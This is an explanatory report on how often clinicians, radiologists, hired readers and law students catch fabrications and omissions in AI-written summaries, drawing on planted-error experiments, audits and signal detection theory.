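# How often human reviewers catch plausible fabrications in AI-generated summaries

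## What counts as catching a fabrication, and how is it measured?

Language models now summarise medical records, legal case files and intelligence reports. Organisations usually rely on a person to check these summaries, because the models sometimes write things that the source documents do not support. An unsupported statement that reads as true is a *fabrication*. Researchers have run experiments to measure how often clinicians, lawyers, hired readers and military cadets catch fabrications.

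Some official rules already depend on how well reviewers catch fabrications. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *One note in three* that in Great Britain an AI scribe (software that drafts the clinical note from a consultation) does not count as a medical device if it summarises for a clinician to review, so its status rests on that review. The stakes are higher for a commander who approves a military strike. This *approver* works from a *target package*, the file that identifies the target and sets out the supporting intelligence, the expected civilian harm and the legal review. If a model wrote the summary, the approver may be the last person able to notice a mistake in it.

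An invented case shows what noticing involves. A surveillance log contains this entry:

> A white pickup entered by the north gate at 06:40. Two men got out, carried four crates into the eastern building and drove off at 07:15. Cloud hid the site from 07:30 until 09:00.

A model summarises it:

> At 06:40 two armed men arrived in a white pickup, carried four crates into the eastern building and drove off at 07:15.

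The word "armed" is fabricated, but every other detail in the sentence is right, and a reviewer can't detect the error from the summary alone. To find it, the reviewer has to treat that one word as a separate claim, find the 06:40 entry in the log and see that it mentions no weapons. If the log is forty pages long, another entry might describe rifles, so the reviewer also has to look for one before calling the word unsupported.

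### Fabrications, distortions and omissions

If the model had written "six crates", the error would be a *distortion*, because the summary would have changed a figure in the log. A reviewer can check for that by comparing the two passages, but the log has no passage to compare with "armed".

The summary also has an *omission*, which means it leaves out something important in the source. It doesn't mention that cloud hid the site for ninety minutes, during which the log cannshow who came or went. It leaves out the north gate too, but few readers would mind. Calling something an omission therefore requires a judgement about importance, whereas anyone can find out whether the log mentions weapons by reading all of it.

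Biro (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, gives the usual argument for why omissions should be harder to see. A clinician can recognise an added or wrong statement while reading the note, but to notice a missing one they must recall what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several other patients, or look it up. The study did not test whether clinicians miss omissions more often than other errors. It did find that omissions were the most common error in the 44 draft notes examined, making up 83% of one commercial scribe's errors and 54% of another's.

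AI judges (models that grade another model's output) detect added or altered facts much more reliably than missing ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error and asked AI judges to score both. Across eight judge designs, the judges ranked the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact, where chance would give 50%. The researchers narrowed the gap by having a model list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note, which replaced an open-ended search for omissions with a series of lookups.

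People may not share this weakness. The same paper cites an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors in AI-drafted messages, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The comparison is loose because the task and texts were different. A plausible reason for the similar rates is that seeing added words helps a reviewer only when they look wrong, and those in a good fabrication don't. A reviewer who reads "armed" in a summary still has to check it against the source.

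### Planted errors, expert audits and user reports

The most direct way to measure how well reviewers catch fabrications is to plant errors in a text and count how many they find. Because the experimenters know which errors they planted, they can calculate a catch rate and compare how people with less time or more training do on the same errors. However, invented errors may not resemble the ones models actually make, and they may matter less than the experimenters intended. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of radiology reports, the researchers planned every inserted error to be clinically significant, yet the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. Some apparent misses in experiments of this kind could therefore be errors that reviewers noticed but reasonably chose not to flag.

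Omissions are hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove facts completely from clinical notes for their test of AI judges, only 71 of 126 attempts passed verification. Most of the rest failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

In an expert audit, experts compare model-written summaries with their sources. Because the errors occurred naturally, an audit can estimate *error prevalence*, the share of reviewed items that contain at least one error. It can give a catch rate only if the auditors also know what the ordinary reviewer did with the same items. There is no answer key, so the count depends on the auditor's standard for what counts as an error.

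In August 2026, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded, simulated or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models did nearly all of the reviewing. One model proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pass on. Two models from different families then tried to refute each of those, and a third settled their disagreements. The panel upheld 618 findings, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one upheld finding.

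The researchers then varied the standard on 115 of the notes, keeping the candidate errors the same. Told to refute every candidate it defensibly could, the panel found a verified failure in 27.8% of these notes. The more lenient of its two main models, working alone under the same instructions, found one in 54.8%. The stricter model, told instead to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before sign-off, found one in 96.5%. There is no outside truth to settle which rate is right, so an error rate means little unless we know what the reviewer was told to count.

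Human judgement did not settle the matter either. Two clinicians checked small, separate samples that mixed upheld findings with rejected ones. One clinician endorsed 20 of 21 upheld findings and the other endorsed 12 of 12, but they also endorsed all 13 rejected findings. Perhaps clinicians hold notes to a stricter standard than the panel did, or perhaps people asked to check a flag tend to accept it. The audit cannot distinguish between these explanations.

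Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations. Three academic urologists worked from the same guidelines and transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists made 369 corrections to AI-written reports, and more than one of them made the same correction in only 20% of cases, though some of that reflects reporting style. Reviewers disagree about omissions too. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged candidate omissions that software had found in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.64 omissions per summary, while both confirmed 2.84, about half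 as many.

User reports are the easiest evidence to collect, and they come from real work. The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues cites a trial by Lukac and colleagues (2025) that covered 48,349 visits and collected errors by survey, and a pilot by Taylor and colleagues (2026) in which physicians evaluated 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18%. These figures include only the errors that somebody noticed. A physician who misses every error will report none, and a fall in reports could mean that the software got better or that people stopped looking. General impressions are no more reliable. According to an Epocrates summary of the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages, 75% of the physicians found the drafts safe, but 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts were sent unedited.

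Audits are useful for estimating how often summaries contain errors, and tests with planted errors for estimating how often reviewers catch them. User reports are useful mainly as examples of what can happen.

### Noticing, correcting and rejecting

Suppose a reviewer questions the word "armed" in a summary, finds nothing in the log to support it, and leaves it in because the men probably were armed. The reviewer has noticed the fabrication, but it still reaches the next reader. Another reviewer might delete the word, and a third might send the whole summary back, which also removes any errors that nobody spotted.

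Experiments measure different parts of catching a fabrication. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians read AI-written medical summaries beside their sources. They highlighted source sentences they thought were important but missing from the summary, which measures noticing, and they edited the summary, which measures correcting. When software flagged suspect passages, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences. The edits alone do not show how many of the other 44% they missed and how many they noticed but left in.

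The *catch rate* is the share of erroneous items that a reviewer notices and then corrects or rejects, and the *miss rate* is one minus that. Both rates depend on whether an item is a statement or a whole document. If a reviewer finds and fixes one of three fabrications in a summary, they have caught a third of the false statements, but a study that scores whole documents might count the summary as a success.

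What an organisation ultimately cares about is *passed errors*, those that remain after review:

passed errors = error prevalence × miss rate

If 30% of summaries contain an error and reviewers miss 60% of the faulty ones, 18% of all summaries still contain an error after review. Adding a second reviewer would cut this to about 11% if the two missed errors independently, but often they will not. *Shared misses* are errors that several reviewers overlook for the same reason. The word "armed", for example, looks as ordinary to the second reader as to the first. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point about panels of AI judges: extra judges can reduce the mistakes peculiar to one judge, but no arrangement of the panel removes the mistakes they share.

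### False alarms and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer could reach a catch rate of 100% by objecting to everything, so catch rates need to be reported alongside the number of *false alarms*, which are objections to correct statements. False alarms can be rare among careful specialists. In *RadMatch*, radiologists logged only 3 errors in 32 readings of reports with no inserted errors.

Overall agreement is a poor substitute for the two figures. Abou Mrad and colleagues give an example in which a judge reviewing 100 notes misses five unsafe ones and wrongly flags five safe ones, so it agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes. If 50 of the notes are unsafe, the judge has caught 45 of them (90%), but if only five are unsafe, it has caught none. They recommend checking a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged, since any misses must be among them.

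Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, combines the two figures. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. The idea is that every statement arouses some degree of suspicion in a reader. Fabricated statements arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the reader objects whenever suspicion passes a certain threshold. If *H* is the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate (the share of correct statements to which the reader objects), the reader's sensitivity is

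d' = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0. The result, d', is the difference between the reader's average suspicion of false statements and of true ones. A d' of zero means the reader objects to both equally often.

A reader who catches 60% of fabrications and objects to 10% of correct statements has a sensitivity, d', of z(60%) − z(10%) = 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.53. Suppose the same reader then has a reason to object less often, such as a superior who dislikes delays, and false alarms drop to 2%. If sensitivity stays the same, z(H) is 1.53 + z(2%) = 1.53 − 2.05 = −0.52, so the catch rate falls to about 30% even though the reader is just as able to tell fabrications from correct statements.

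The table follows this reader through 1,000 statements, 50 of them fabricated.

| False alarm rate | Catch rate | Fabrications caught (of 50) | Correct statements challenged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 38 | 190 |
| 10% | 60% | 30 | 95 |
| 5% | 46% | 23 | 48 |
| 2% | 30% | 15 | 19 |
| 1% | 21% | 11 | 10 |

No single row is correct, because the right threshold depends on how serious a missed fabrication is, how disruptive a needless query is, and how common fabrications are. The arithmetic assumes that suspicion follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of real readers. Still, it shows why a catch rate alone is hard to interpret. Two groups with rates of 60% and 30% may differ in skill, or only in how willing they are to query a claim.

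Low d' and a high threshold need different remedies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists factors that stop people from detecting the relevant cues, including badly designed interfaces, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training. Putting the log next to the summary should raise d' because the reviewer has more evidence to use. Telling reviewers that nobody will blame them for a wrong query should lower the threshold, which raises both catches and false alarms.

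### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes how this leads people to rely too heavily on a system's outputs and fail to detect the wrong ones.

Human-factors researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. An *error of commission* is acting on machine output that is wrong. For example, an approver treats the two men as fighters because the summary describes them as armed, even though the log is one click away. An *error of omission* is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. For example, the approver never asks what happened between 07:30 and 09:00 because nothing in the summary raised the question. The second term is confusing because an omission in a summary is the model's failure, not the reader's, though it can easily lead to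 an error of omission.

In signal detection terms, the bias may raise the threshold of a reader who still checks, so that they need stronger grounds before contradicting the machine. A long run of correct summaries might have this effect. Or the reader may stop opening the source, which lowers d'. A lower threshold would then mostly produce more false alarms, because someone who has not seen the log has almost no way to tell "armed" from "white".

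## How often do clinicians catch errors in AI-drafted messages and notes?

Patients now send doctors many of their questions through a web portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The model drafts a reply, and a physician edits and sends it. The physician is usually the last person who can catch an error in the draft before it reaches the patient.

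### Replies to patients

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested whether physicians catch errors in AI-drafted replies to patients. They recruited 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites of one hospital system in the Baltimore-Washington area and gave them 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. The researchers looked at whether the physicians' edits removed these errors before they "sent" the replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

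One faulty draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child whose symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and 15 missed the child's ketoacidosis. Only one physician dealt with all four errors, and may have been unusually careful or just lucky. If each physician had a one in three chance of catching each error, independently of the others, any one physician would have had a 1 in 81 chance of catching all four, and there would have been about a one in five chance that at least one of the 20 would do so.

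About two thirds of the physicians missed the error, and 35% to 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so roughly a quarter must have edited something else and left the error in. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of review would count those replies as checked.

A physician could find most of these errors without opening another document, unlike the word "armed" in the surveillance summary. The signs of a clot and of ketoacidosis were in the patient's message, and the vaccination advice conflicted with current guidance that a primary care physician might be expected to know. But recognising ketoacidosis takes clinical judgement, whereas checking "armed" takes only a search of the log. The study therefore measures how often physicians catch plausible mistakes in a draft, which is similar but not identical to how often they catch fabrications. Some physicians may also have noticed the misspelled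 drug name and thought it harmless, though that would hardly explain missing the error about the sick child.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% called them trustworthy and 70% called them accurate, while 80% said the drafts reduced their mental workload. These ratings are understandable, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error.

The sample was small, so for an error that 7 of 20 physicians caught, the 95% confidence interval on the catch rate is about 18% to 57%. The average over four errors is more precise, but four errors cover few of the mistakes a model can make. All the physicians came from one hospital system, and 22% of the drafts contained errors, so physicians who see errors more or less often may check differently. The setting was also simulated. The physicians may have been less careful because they knew no patient would read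 the reply, or more careful because they knew researchers would.

The researchers suggest several reasons for the misses, including automation bias, fatigue and *functional fixedness*, which here means failing to think of another diagnosis once the draft has offered a plausible one. They also suggest that a run of sound drafts may have dulled the physicians' attention. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Every physician worked from AI drafts, so the experiment also doesn't show whether the same physicians would have recognised ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. Answering that requires comparing good and bad machine advice, as in the mammography study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes and the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

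### Doctors who know there may be an error

Doctors do much better when they are asked whether a text contains a mistake. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) of 3,848 clinical texts, each of which is either correct or contains a single error. The errors concern the diagnosis, the next step in management, the treatment, the drug or the organism causing the illness. Two doctors reviewed 569 texts from the test set, about half of which is faulty. For each text, they had to say whether it contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it.

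The first doctor correctly judged whether there was an error in 79.6% of the texts, and the second in 71.6%. Someone guessing would get about half right. When the doctors also had to identify the sentence containing the error, their scores fell to 66% and 67%.

These accuracy scores combine results on faulty and correct texts. The benchmark's results by error type allow a rough estimate of the catch rate. Weighted by how common each type is in the test set, those results imply that the first doctor flagged about 81% of the faulty texts and the second about 71%. The false alarm rates would then be about 22% and 28%. Both doctors located the faulty sentence in about 66% of the faulty texts.

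These doctors may have caught more errors than the physicians who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts because they objected more readily, rather than because they were more skilled. The first MEDEC doctor's figures give a sensitivity, *d'*, of about 1.65. If a doctor with that sensitivity objected to only 2% of correct texts, which seems more realistic for someone working through an inbox, they would catch about 34% of faulty ones, almost the same as in the message experiment. This is only an illustration, because the texts and errors differ so much. Still, telling doctors that a text may be wrong, and giving them a set in which half the texts are, encourages them to object far more readily than they would at work.

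The doctors had no source to compare the texts with, so they could find an error only if it clashed with medical knowledge or with the rest of the text. The researchers made sure that many did. Some texts were real notes from hospitals in Washington state, and medical students planted errors in them that each had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. The rest came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer written into the patient's story.

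Both doctors corrected an unlikely diagnosis in one exam case but missed a more plausible error in another. In the first case, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game, and the text diagnoses aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. The text also reports no heart murmur, which makes that diagnosis unlikely, and both doctors changed it to hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. In the other, a woman with fatigue and heartburn has a stool test for hidden blood, but the correct version sends her for an endoscopy. A stool test is reasonable in such a note, and the second doctor marked the text as correct. The first doctor objected instead to a missing follow-up to an earlier biopsy.

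Studies should also ask reviewers where the error is. In the real hospital notes, the first doctor correctly judged whether there was an error 76% of the time, but correctly answered which sentence contained it only 42% of the time. In about a third of those notes, the doctor rightly said that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place. Sending such a note back might still help, but editing the suspected sentence would leave the error in and perhaps add another.

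In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 radiologists 100 reports written by people, half of which contained planted errors, 64 in all. The radiologists caught between 36% and 94% of the errors, or 65% on average, and the four trainees did worst. They raised false alarms on only 2% to 8% of reports. The fastest reader spent about 109 seconds on each report and the slowest spent 193.

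Omissions did not seem especially hard to see in this study. Pooled across the 12 readers, the catch rate was about 62% both for omissions and for wrongly inserted words, which fits the similar rates in the message experiment. However, many of the radiology omissions were easy to check because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the report. For example, a report might describe fluid in the sinuses in its findings and then conclude that the scan was normal.

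Shen and colleagues also tested naturally occurring errors. They mixed 50 reports that had failed quality control at two other hospitals with 50 sound ones and gave them to three more radiologists. A trainee caught 62% of the errors and a more experienced radiologist caught 72%. Their counterparts caught somewhat fewer of the planted errors, so the planted errors were not obviously unrealistically easy to catch. But quality control had already caught the natural errors, and the test may have left out subtler ones.

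Specialists asked to list every error in AI-written reports seem to find a good share of them. In *RadMatch*, radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading when the report contained one or two inserted errors, 2.7 when it contained three or four, and 4.2 when it contained five to seven. Some of the logged errors may not have been the inserted ones, so these averages are not catch rates.

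### Checking against the full record

Other studies let reviewers compare a summary with its source. In *CARE*, three clinicians did this, taking about 11 minutes per document. Without software flags, they highlighted an average of 50% of the important facts that the summary had left out. Two of them found 70% and 63%, while the third found 20%.

Some of those misses were probably disagreements about what mattered. An AI model, GPT-5, produced the answer key, and the clinicians often judged importance differently. They highlighted about 33 source sentences per document, but only 15% of these matched an omission in the key. The key also matched two independent clinicians' labels slightly less closely than those labels matched each other.

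Without flags, the three clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the hallucinated sentences. They may not have recognised all of those sentences as false, so this figure may overstate how many they caught. One reported rewriting most summaries from scratch. When software flagged suspect sentences, the clinicians also edited 58% of the unflagged ones, most of which were presumably accurate. Someone who rewrites half of all sentences will remove about half of the fabrications even without noticing any. Removing a fabrication makes the patient safer whether or not the clinician noticed it, but a reviewer who edits more lightly could not expect to remove as many.

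*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment at NYU Langone Health, a hospital group in New York. It used 100 admissions, each with two accounts of the patient's stay, one written by physicians and one by a language model. Ten trainee doctors read each record for 10 minutes and then had only 3 minutes to improve each account, without being told who had written it. Eight senior physicians also read the record before comparing the edited versions.

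The trainees changed 32% of the text in the AI accounts and 45% in the physicians' accounts. The senior physicians judged that the edited physician version had fewer confabulations (the study's word for fabrications and other erroneous entries) in 26% of comparisons, and that the edited AI version had fewer in 9.5%. They saw no difference in the rest. Most differences were slight, and the AI accounts were more complete.

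William Small, the lead author, warned in Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* that AI text can convince clinicians that it is correct. The experiment is compatible with that, but it doesn't give a catch rate, because the comparison covers only the errors left after editing. The AI accounts may have had more errors to begin with. The tool relied on older models that could not read a whole record at once, so it worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Separating the two explanations would require counting the errors in each account before the trainees edited it.

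In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) asked reviewers to judge unedited summaries against the full record. Seven British primary care doctors invented 70 patient records, each covering ten consultations. GPT-4 and one of the doctors then each summarised every record in about 100 words. Three other doctors rated each pair of summaries without being told who had written which, though they guessed correctly about 90% of the time.

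The raters noted 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the doctors' own. They called only one of these a hallucination: an AI summary's statement that a patient's diabetes medication had been increased "due to worsening control". According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the drug, and the blood test for diabetes control had not yet been repeated. The dose increase was real, and worsening control is a common reason for one, so a reader would have little cause to question the explanation without opening the record.

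Nobody planted errors in these summaries, so the 11 inaccuracies could be nearly all of GPT-4's errors or a small fraction of them. The doctors took a median of seven minutes to read and absorb a record when preparing their own summaries, and each later rated 60 summaries of 30 records, so checking every statement would have taken a long time. The researchers could have estimated a rough catch rate by comparing the three ratings of each summary. If a second rater finds half of the errors that the first one found, the second rater's catch rate is probably about half. This estimate would be too high if the raters tended to miss the same errors.

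The study does show that summaries written by doctors can also be inaccurate. Fox and colleagues used AI models to audit 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found that every note differed from the transcript of its consultation in at least one way that mattered. A hospital deciding whether to use AI summaries should therefore compare the errors left after review with those in its existing notes.

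### Why trials in live use give no catch rate

*Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes of AI-Generated Hospital Course Summaries* (Grolleau et al., 2026) covers ten weeks in which a language model wrote overnight summaries of patients' stays at a Stanford hospital in Redwood City, California. The 11 physicians on the unit could use, edit or ignore the summaries. The tool produced 1,274 daily summaries covering 384 discharges, according to TechTarget, and physicians used its text in 57% of the final discharge notes.

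According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), physicians gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries. They judged that 88% had no potential for harm and one was likely to cause moderate harm. They found missing information in 25%, factual mistakes in 20% and made-up content in 2%.

These figures depend on what the physicians noticed. If they reported no errors that weren't there,

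reported errors = error prevalence × catch rate

If a physician reports made-up content in 2% of summaries and catches 80% of it, the tool makes something up in 2.5% of summaries. If the catch rate is one third, as in the message experiment, 6% of summaries contain a fabrication, and the physician misses it in 4% of all summaries. At a catch rate of 10%, the figures are 20% and 18%. The trial's results fit all three catch rates equally well. The harm ratings have the same weakness, because physicians can't rate the danger of an error they missed.

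The physicians' use of the drafts doesn't show how often they caught errors. Those who ignored a draft may have spotted an error or preferred to write their own, and those who used one may have checked it line by line or not at all.

These physicians probably caught more than an outsider would have. They were treating the patients, so they knew things that were not in the notes. Many of the missing items they reported concerned events after the overnight draft, or test results stored elsewhere in the hospital's systems. The tool also linked each statement to its source note, which makes checking quicker.

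Knowing the patient can also expose fabrications. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes and found that two recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. The clinician who made the call knows that no examination took place and can catch the error by reading the line. A colleague who reads the note a month later doesn't know this and would expect the note to include an examination.

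To measure the catch rate in live use, a hospital would have to keep the original drafts. Independent reviewers would check a random sample against the records, list the errors, and see which remained in the signed notes. Researchers could instead plant errors in some drafts, provided that someone removed any the physicians missed before they reached a patient's record. Either design would also show whether physicians check less after months of use, which feedback forms cannot.

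The table lists what each study's reviewers could see and how long they had. The catch rates are not directly comparable because the errors differ. The *MEDEC* doctors caught more without a source than the *CARE* clinicians did with the full source. Many of the *MEDEC* errors contradicted the text around them, while the *CARE* clinicians had to find facts that were missing from the summary.

| Study | Reviewers | What they could check against | Time | Catch rate |
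|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues, via PcMED Project | 20 primary care physicians | The patient's message | No limit reported | About 33% of faulty drafts |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | 2 doctors, asked to look for errors | Nothing beyond the text | No limit reported | About 81% and 71% of faulty texts; about 66% with the right sentence (estimates) |
| Shen and colleagues | 12 radiologists, asked to look for errors | Other parts of the same report | 109 to 193 seconds per report | 36% to 94% of planted errors, 65% on average |
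| *CARE*, without flags | 3 clinicians | Full source | About 11 minutes per document | 50% of omissions noticed; 47% of hallucinated sentences removed or rewritten |
| Small and colleagues | 10 trainee doctors | Full record | 10 minutes to read, 3 to edit | None: no count of errors before editing |
| Shemtob and colleagues | 7 primary care doctors | Full record | No limit reported | None: no answer key |
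| Grolleau and colleagues, via epocrates | 11 hospital physicians | Full record and their own knowledge of the patient | Ordinary working conditions | None: only errors that physicians reported |

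## How often do lawyers and other professional readers catch errors when they have the source?

The *MEDEC* doctors knew they were looking for errors but had no source to check against. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) tested readers who had the source as well. The readers were paid by the hour, could take as much time as they wanted, and were told to list as many flaws in each summary as they could. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately hidden. Readers found it 27% of the time, or 45% if they also saw criticisms written by a language model.

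### Searching for a hidden flaw

The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages of roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each summary covered one topic from a passage in a paragraph or less. For each topic, one of the hired readers wrote an honest summary and a misleading one. The misleading summary had to contain a flaw that was clearly wrong but slow to discover. The writer could contradict a detail that was hard to find in the passage, or leave out something important that was easy to overlook. A language model wrote a third summary.

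Each of the three summaries went to two readers, one who saw up to eight machine-written criticisms of it and one who saw none. The six readers were all different people, and none had seen the passage before.

The writer of each misleading summary also wrote down its hidden flaw. The writer then decided whether any of the readers' objections described that flaw and whether each of the other objections was valid. The answer key therefore didn't depend on what readers noticed, although a lenient writer might have accepted a vague objection as a match.

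| | No machine criticisms | With machine criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: hidden flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: valid objections per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: share of objections judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries: at least one objection | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The paper gives both catch rates as plus or minus 5 points, which is one standard error. The 95% confidence intervals are about twice as wide, roughly 17% to 37% without machine criticisms and 35% to 55% with them. The criticisms probably helped, but the gain could be from about 4 to 32 points.

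The share of valid objections barely differed between the two groups, which suggests that readers who saw eight criticisms did not find the hidden flaw by luck, simply by accepting them all. In both groups, the person who had written the summary judged more than a quarter of the objections invalid.

In one published example, a reader reviewed a summary conscientiously but missed the planted error. The passage describes the duties of two government bodies in Azerbaijan. In the honest summary, the interior ministry prevents offences "by the police service and ministry staff", and in the misleading one the writer changed the police to judges. The reader, who worked without machine criticisms, gave the misleading version 5 out of 7 and complained that it left out some of each body's responsibilities. Those complaints were reasonable, since readers of the honest summary made them too. The writer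 rated the planted error as minor, although the instructions asked for severe ones.

Reluctance to object is unlikely to explain the 27%, because these readers were told to object as often as they could. Even so, they averaged fewer than one objection per misleading summary. It seems more likely that they never reached the relevant sentence or didn't see that it conflicted with the summary. They were also told to read only as much of the passage as they needed. In an earlier version of the experiment, readers without help spent about six minutes on each summary, which is barely enough time to read 1,500 words once at an ordinary speed.

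Selective reading can catch a changed detail, because a reader who wonders about the judges only has to find the sentence on the interior ministry. But a reader can't confirm that a detail was added, such as "armed" in the surveillance summary, without reading the whole log. The 27% therefore describes people who search a source for what they need, which is probably how most reviewers work. Someone who read every line might do better.

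### An old experiment that still applies

The models in this study are several generations out of date. This affects the 45% figure, because a current model would write different and probably better criticisms. It hardly affects the 27% figure, because people wrote the misleading summaries and other people read them, with no model involved.

The 27% figure probably understates how often readers catch errors in ordinary summaries, because a person who sets out to mislead chooses a flaw that is hard to find, and many of a model's fabrications will be easier to spot. But the same study found that readers had nothing to criticise in over 30% of the summaries by its best models, compared with under 15% for its worst. Part of that gap must come from better summaries, but some of it may come from errors that are harder to see.

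Readers also seem to have missed flaws in model-written summaries. Readers without help objected to 54% of these summaries, and readers with help objected to 78%. If all those objections were fair, at least 24 of every 100 summaries had a flaw that unaided readers missed. However, most of the extra objections were minor complaints about missing information, and Saunders and colleagues concede that some were nit-picking, so the results for the hidden flaws are a better measure.

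### Law students with AI summaries

Lawyers spend much of their time checking statements against documents, so law would be a natural field for repeating this test. Experiments in law have so far measured other things.

For *Building a Better Lawyer* (2024), Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues recruited 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them, with no time limit. The researchers randomly gave them a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both, or neither.

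The students answered between 85.4% and 87.7% of the factual questions correctly, with no significant difference between the groups. Highlighting alone cut the average time from about 22 minutes to 16, but the summaries alone saved no time.

The experiment did not measure a catch rate because the summaries had no errors to catch. The researchers used only summaries that two attorneys had both rated ready for publication. The students also could not have relied on the summaries much to answer the questions. One summary says only that the defendant tried to collect a debt by giving false and misleading information, while one of the questions asked in which state a debt collector had an address for service. Students with AI help were as likely as the others to scroll to the end of each complaint, but they had little reason to stop early.

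The study shows how well people look up a fact once they know which fact to look for. Students found about 81% to 84% of the answers without guessing, assuming a guess had a one in four chance of being right. OpenAI's readers, who had to work out which statements to doubt, found 27% of the hidden flaws. The people, texts and tasks all differ, so the gap only suggests that choosing what to check is harder than checking it. A reviewer asked whether the men were armed, according to the log, would probably answer correctly, but a reviewer who isn't asked has to think of the question first.

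The students got about one in seven answers wrong, even with the question in front of them. They were under no time pressure, but they were paid the same $20 however well they did.

Nielsen and colleagues also describe a study by Norkute and colleagues (2021) of two legally trained employees whose job was to review AI summaries of complaints for a legal information service. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the summary cut their review time from 148 to 83 seconds per complaint. The study could have measured a catch rate, since professional reviewers had the source on screen, but the researchers did not score the quality of the reviews. The employees may have found the same errors faster or checked less.

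### Errors left in finished legal work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, came closer to measuring what reviewers miss. They ran a randomised trial with 127 students from the law schools of Minnesota and Michigan. Each student completed six assignments that a junior lawyer might get, such as a memo for a partner, a client email and an analysis of a complaint. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them.

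Students' work contained four hallucinations when done without AI, three with Vincent AI and eleven with o1-preview, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, which describes the paper's March 2025 version. Each student did two assignments in each condition, so there were about 254 pieces of work per condition. Even the o1-preview work had only about one hallucination for every 23 pieces.

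These counts include only errors that the students missed and someone later found in the finished work, so they don't give a catch rate. If o1-preview's answers contained 15 hallucinations, the students caught 4, or 27%, the same share as OpenAI's readers. If the answers contained 110, the students caught 90%. To calculate the catch rate, the researchers would need to count the hallucinations in the tools' original answers.

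For the same reason, Vincent AI's low count doesn't show that students checked its work more carefully. The tool may have produced fewer fabrications, or its links to legal sources may have made checking easier. The counts are also small. If hallucinations were equally likely with o1-preview and without AI, a split at least as uneven as eleven to four would still occur about one time in eight.

In one assignment, students analysed a single complaint that the researchers supplied, a task that resembled reviewing a summary against its source. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that students with o1-preview did more accurate work on this assignment than students without AI, although the evidence on accuracy was otherwise mixed. The tool may have read the complaint well, or the students may have corrected its output well, and the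 score does not distinguish between the two.

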